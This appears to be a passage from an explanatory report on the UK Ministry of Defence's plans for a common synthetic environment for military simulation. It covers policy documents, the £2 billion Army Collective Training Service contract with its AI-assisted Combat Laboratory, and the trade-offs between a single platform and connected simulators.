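There is no sign of a contract with a NATO body either. Harper was still urging the alliance to try a proof of concept in 2020, so NATO had presumably not bought one by then. Improbable claimed in its sales material that it worked across the alliance, but it could have been referring only to its contracts with Britain and the United States, both NATO members.

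## Did the MoD get its single environment?

As far as the public record shows, the MoD does not have one simulated world that all its planners and trainers share. It no longer describes one as the goal and now plans a set of connected systems. It has kept buying simulation tools separately, and its largest purchase, a £2 billion training contract signed in June 2026, is for the Army alone.

### From "single" to "common"

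The March 2021 command paper, *Defence in a Competitive Age*, promised £1.5 billion over ten years for a "digital backbone" of networks, cloud storage and shared data, which any common simulation would need. In November 2021, when Improbable's demonstrator was two and a half years old, Strategic Command published a strategy that listed "creation of the Defence Synthetic Environment". The name no longer included the word "single".

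The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 could be read as calling for one synthetic environment or several. techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review* quotes its call for a "common digital foundation of data, synthetic environments, and networks", with "environments" in the plural. The review also called for a virtual training environment within the ministry's common digital architecture. *Briefing Note Spending Review 2025* (2025), a summary by the small consultancy Metier Solutions, describes the review as calling for a "unified virtual environment".

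In October 2025, an MP asked about progress on the training environment. Defence minister Al Carns replied that the MoD was conducting a "discovery phase" to understand how it would work across the armed forces, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025). In government software projects, discovery is when a team studies the problem before building anything. Carns gave no budget, date or supplier. The MoD had commissioned Improbable's demonstrator more than six years earlier, though for planning rather than training.

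*The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), published on 30 June, mentions the idea in paragraph 23 of its second chapter. The paragraph is about the Digital Targeting Web, a system for quickly passing information from sensors to the people who choose targets, and then to the weapons. The web is to be "supported by a common synthetic environment". An MoD official had used almost the same words to Janes in June 2025, so a year of planning had added little public detail.

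The plan allocates £1.8 billion to the web and £5.5 billion to the digital backbone over four years. The table with those figures has no line for the synthetic environment, and the paragraph includes no programme, date or supplier. The money could be in either total, or in the sensitive spending that the plan leaves out. The MoD has to report to Parliament on the plan every year, starting by July 2027.

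Another MP then asked what the common synthetic environment was. The reply of 15 July, in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), is the fullest official definition so far. It describes the Common Synthetic Environment as a connected set of data, models, simulations and AI services, built on the digital backbone, that gives users a shared picture of the battlespace. It is "not a single simulator or software application", and users would train, experiment and rehearse operations in it.

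Improbable's demonstrator joined models from many sources, so it was not a single simulator either. But it ran them on one platform, which the words "or software application" in the new definition seem to rule out. That definition is closer to the MoD's 2023 policy of several architectures sharing common data.

The July answer is also in the present tense, as if the environment already existed. Nine months earlier, Carns had said the work was still in discovery. He may have been describing something else, but more likely some of the parts exist, such as the networks and some of the simulations, and the MoD has not yet joined them up.

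### How connected systems differ from one platform

A single platform keeps one record of the simulated world. When a helicopter moves, the platform updates its position in that record, and every model that needs the position reads it from there. Connected simulators each keep their own copy of the world and send each other messages about changes.

The copies never match exactly. A helicopter flying at 70 metres a second covers 14 metres in the fifth of a second that a message might take to arrive. Simulators estimate the helicopter's current position from its last known speed and direction, which works until the pilot turns. For a moment after the turn, the helicopter may be behind trees in the pilot's simulator while the tank gunner's simulator shows a clear shot at it.

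The systems also need a rule for which one determines the outcome of an event. Under one long-established convention, the gunner's simulator reports where the shell exploded, and the helicopter's simulator calculates the damage. If two suppliers model armour differently, the same shell may destroy one supplier's helicopter and only scratch the other's. A single platform can apply the same damage model to every participant.

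Connecting separate systems lets each supplier keep its software and lets the MoD replace one part without replacing the rest. A fault in one simulator also need not stop the others. Linking 20 simulators directly to one another would take 190 connections, but if they all use a common standard for messages, each needs only one adapter.

The "shared representation" in the July answer still depends on common terrain and models, which nobody was maintaining for the MoD in 2025. If the ministry fixes this, connected systems could provide much of what people wanted from a single environment.

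### What the MoD bought meanwhile

The phrase from the 2021 strategy did become a programme. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Synthetic Environment Programme (DSEP) Core Team Resources* (2024) records the £3 million order to i3Works for the programme's core team, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MoD placed the order under a framework for hiring digital specialists, so it was buying people's time rather than a simulation. If a specialist costs about £150,000 a year, £3 million pays for 20 specialists for a year, who could have written requirements and run trials but not built a shared world for the armed forces. The order ended seven months before Carns described the training environment as still in discovery, and no published order continuing the work is known.

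In December 2024 Hadean won a £20 million agreement, more than 50 times the price of the cloud demonstrator it had built for the Army. Hadean's technology, like Skyral's, spreads a large simulation over many computers. The ministry was therefore paying two rival British companies for similar technology. This is sensible if it wants competition, but does not by itself bring a single environment closer.

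The MoD also kept a much cheaper tool, Command Professional Edition, the professional version of a commercial computer game about air and naval warfare. Halldale's *UK MOD Renews £1.86 Million Simulation Licence* reports that in September 2026 the software's maker, Matrix Pro Sims, won a two-year renewal of a licence covering the whole MoD. For less than £1 million a year, staff can use it for training, education, experiments, planning and analysis, which are most of the purposes of the Common Synthetic Environment. Captain Eugene Morgan, who heads the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, called it "a credible environment" for exploring ideas and challenging assumptions. Unlike the demonstrator, it does not simulate power cuts or fleeing civilians, but many questions about ships and aircraft can be studied without them.

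### The Army's £2 billion contract

The Army Collective Training System (ACTS), which official notices call a "Service", grew out of the programme that Improbable's 2020 pathfinder was meant to inform. Ebbutt's *British Army aims for entirely new collective training capability* reproduced an Army diagram of a proposed "CTTP Single Synthetic Environment" and quoted an officer who found the existing arrangements "increasingly constraining".

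When Raytheon UK announced a bidding team that included Improbable Defence, Shephard's *I/ITSEC 2022* put the contract at more than £600 million for the first ten years, plus £200 million of investment. By August 2023 the expected price had risen to between £1.9 billion and £2.5 billion over 15 years, according to the MoD's tender, *Army Collective Training Service (ACTS)* (Ministry of Defence, 2023). The ministry attributed the upper figure to inflation and uncertainty about how much training the Army would need.

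Under the tender's two-stage competition, the two best bidders would receive paid development contracts before making final offers. In February 2026 the MoD gave Raytheon a further £4.91 million without competition, for early work to reduce the risks of the changeover, according to the Ministry of Defence's *ACTS Early Works and Risk Reduction (EWRR)* (2026). The main contract followed on 29 June, the day before the investment plan came out. D3 Tenders' *Army Collective Training Service (ACTS)* (2026), a copy of the official record, gives the value as £1,946,794,337.67, near the bottom of the 2023 range, and records two bids.

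Most of the services in the tender have little to do with software. The contractor was to schedule exercises, run facilities, handle logistics and supply actors to play civilians and enemies, as well as provide simulation and data modelling. The £2 billion therefore covers 15 years of Army training, and nobody has published how much of it will pay for a simulated world.

### The Combat Laboratory and its AI

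The simulated part is called the Combat Laboratory. The MoD's announcement, *AI battle lab to prepare British Army for modern warfare*, describes a digital platform that combines simulation, live systems and data analysis. It is meant to train up to 60,000 soldiers a year, in exercises of 100 to 50,000 people. Raytheon UK's *Omnia Training secures contract to transform British Army training* (2026) places the Combat Laboratory on top of two other layers, modular software and services run by a joint team. Raytheon UK expects the whole system to be fully working by 2030.

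The MoD wants AI to assess operations, spot patterns and monitor soldiers' performance. In an invented example, 40 companies attack the same simulated village over a year, and the system records every vehicle's position and every radio message. The software finds that companies that sent in their reserve within ten minutes lost a fifth fewer soldiers than the rest. An instructor who saw only three of the attacks would probably miss this. But better companies may do everything faster, so to test whether the timing of the reserve matters, the Army would need to rerun the attack with the same troops and change only that.

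AI is also meant to help create the simulated people. Skyral's techUK article describes a crowd near a market when a patrol comes under fire. Some people run into danger, families move differently from young men, and a few post on social media. The company claims the approach would work for almost any city in the world, given the right data.

Realism is less of a problem in training than in a planning tool, which has to predict what a particular city would do. A training crowd only has to be plausible and varied enough that soldiers can't learn its habits. Soldiers can still learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if simulated civilians always scatter at a warning shot, soldiers may come to rely on that. Neither Skyral nor the MoD has published tests of the crowd's behaviour, and Raytheon UK promises "ethical oversight to ensure accuracy" for the AI analysis without explaining what that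 involves.

Raytheon UK also expects the contract to double the Army's fighting power within three years and triple it by the end of the decade. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, set those targets for the whole force in 2024, when he also had new weapons and drones in mind. Better training may contribute, but the company gives no way to measure how much.

### How much of it is Skyral's?

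Skyral describes its platform as "at the core" of the new system, but its share has not been published. Defence Online's *Army Collective Training Service (ACTS)* (2026) reproduces an August correction to the contract record, in which the only change to the contractor's details was to Raytheon's legal name.

Two other companies have disclosed their shares. Rheinmetall, the German arms manufacturer, will receive just under €1 billion, according to its *Contract worth almost €1 billion* (2026). Its work includes managing training sites and logistics. Calian UK has a 15-year agreement worth £159 million, according to Rozouvan's *Calian UK secures 15-year contract with Raytheon UK to support ACTS programme* (2026). If both sums come out of the £1.95 billion, roughly £900 million remains for Raytheon, Capita, Cervus, Skyral and the other suppliers.

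Even a small part of that would matter to Skyral. A 5% share of the whole contract, for example, would bring in about £6.5 million a year, half of the company's annualised turnover up to the end of 2024. The MoD's announcement does disclose that Skyral's software and Cervus's platforms have together received more than £2 million in government innovation funding.

The Combat Laboratory will not be a single product either. Raytheon UK's *Welcome to Omnia Training* lists Rheinmetall's Osiris system and the Skyral platform as separate parts of the consortium's offer, with Raytheon integrating the data. The MoD's announcement does not mention the Common Synthetic Environment, so it is unclear whether the Army's system will have to connect to it.

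### The arguments for and against sharing one world

Some of the usual arguments for a single environment are arguments for simulation in general. BAE Systems promoted its own version, Project OdySSEy, in *Gaming the System*, a sponsored Shephard article. The article points out that Britain has too little airspace for the air training it will need, that live exercises with distant allies are expensive, and that forces can practise in a simulator without being watched. These points are true, but separate simulators already offer many of the same benefits.

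The better argument for a shared environment is that it is easier to update. If Ukrainian forces found a new way to jam a common type of drone, engineers could update one model of the drone, and every service would train against the new behaviour within days. With separate simulators, the MoD would have to ask each supplier for the change and probably pay each of them. A shared environment also lets the services find problems with one another's plans, such as the Army expecting air cover when the RAF has sent the aircraft elsewhere.

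Cost is the most obvious objection. The Army's programme alone rose from an expected £80 million a year to about £130 million, although the two figures may not cover the same work. The House of Lords Library reports broader doubts that the funding and delivery plans behind the defence review and investment plan are sufficient. Supporters can fairly reply that duplicated simulators cost money too. Without a published price for the Common Synthetic Environment, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether sharing would save more than it costs.

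Security is harder to deal with. A realistic simulation of a fighter needs the true range of its radar, which is secret. A reservist who joins the same simulation from an ordinary network can estimate that range from how far away the fighter reacts, even if the number is never shown. The MoD could put everyone on a secret network, but that would exclude many users and some allies. Or it could run a separate copy at each level of secrecy, with deliberately imprecise radar data in the lower ones, but then it would no longer have a single environment. In its investment plan, the MoD promises a first usable version of a defence-wide secret cloud later in 2026. Secret simulations could run together there, but reservists on ordinary networks still couldn't join them without being able to infer secret information.

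A shared environment could also leave the MoD dependent on its supplier. The ministry has some experience of this, since Improbable sold its defence business four years after starting the demonstrator. In *The UK's £2bn AI 'Combat Laboratory' for the British Army*, Stanciuc (2026) contrasts the government's talk of sovereignty with a contract led by an American-owned company, with nearly half going to a German one. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the MoD's announcement applies the word "sovereign" only to Skyral's and Cervus's products, whose intellectual property it describes as "firmly under UK control". But a British company's control of a product doesn't give the MoD control of it, and a Luxembourg firm led the investors who bought Skyral. The ministry would be safer if it owned the terrain and models and insisted on open interfaces, so that it could replace any supplier. The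 risk of dependence is a good reason to prefer connected systems to a single platform.

Older simulators push the MoD in the same direction. Many are for aircraft and vehicles that will serve for decades, and moving these simulators to a new platform would mean rewriting and retesting software that works. Some also have their own contracts. A Find a Tender notice for the Command and Staff Trainer, which trains senior commanders and their headquarters, provides for three years of support and up to four more. Under the ACTS tender, the winner might have to take over existing contracts, and the early work in 2026 included a plan for the old equipment. Suppliers outside the five-member consortium are also still active. Halldale's *British Army Tests Integrated Live Virtual Training* reports that in September 2026 one of them, Elbit Systems UK, was supporting a large Army exercise that combined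 live, virtual and constructive training.

Adapters can connect many of these systems without replacing them, but the MoD would have to pay separately to correct the terrain in each one.
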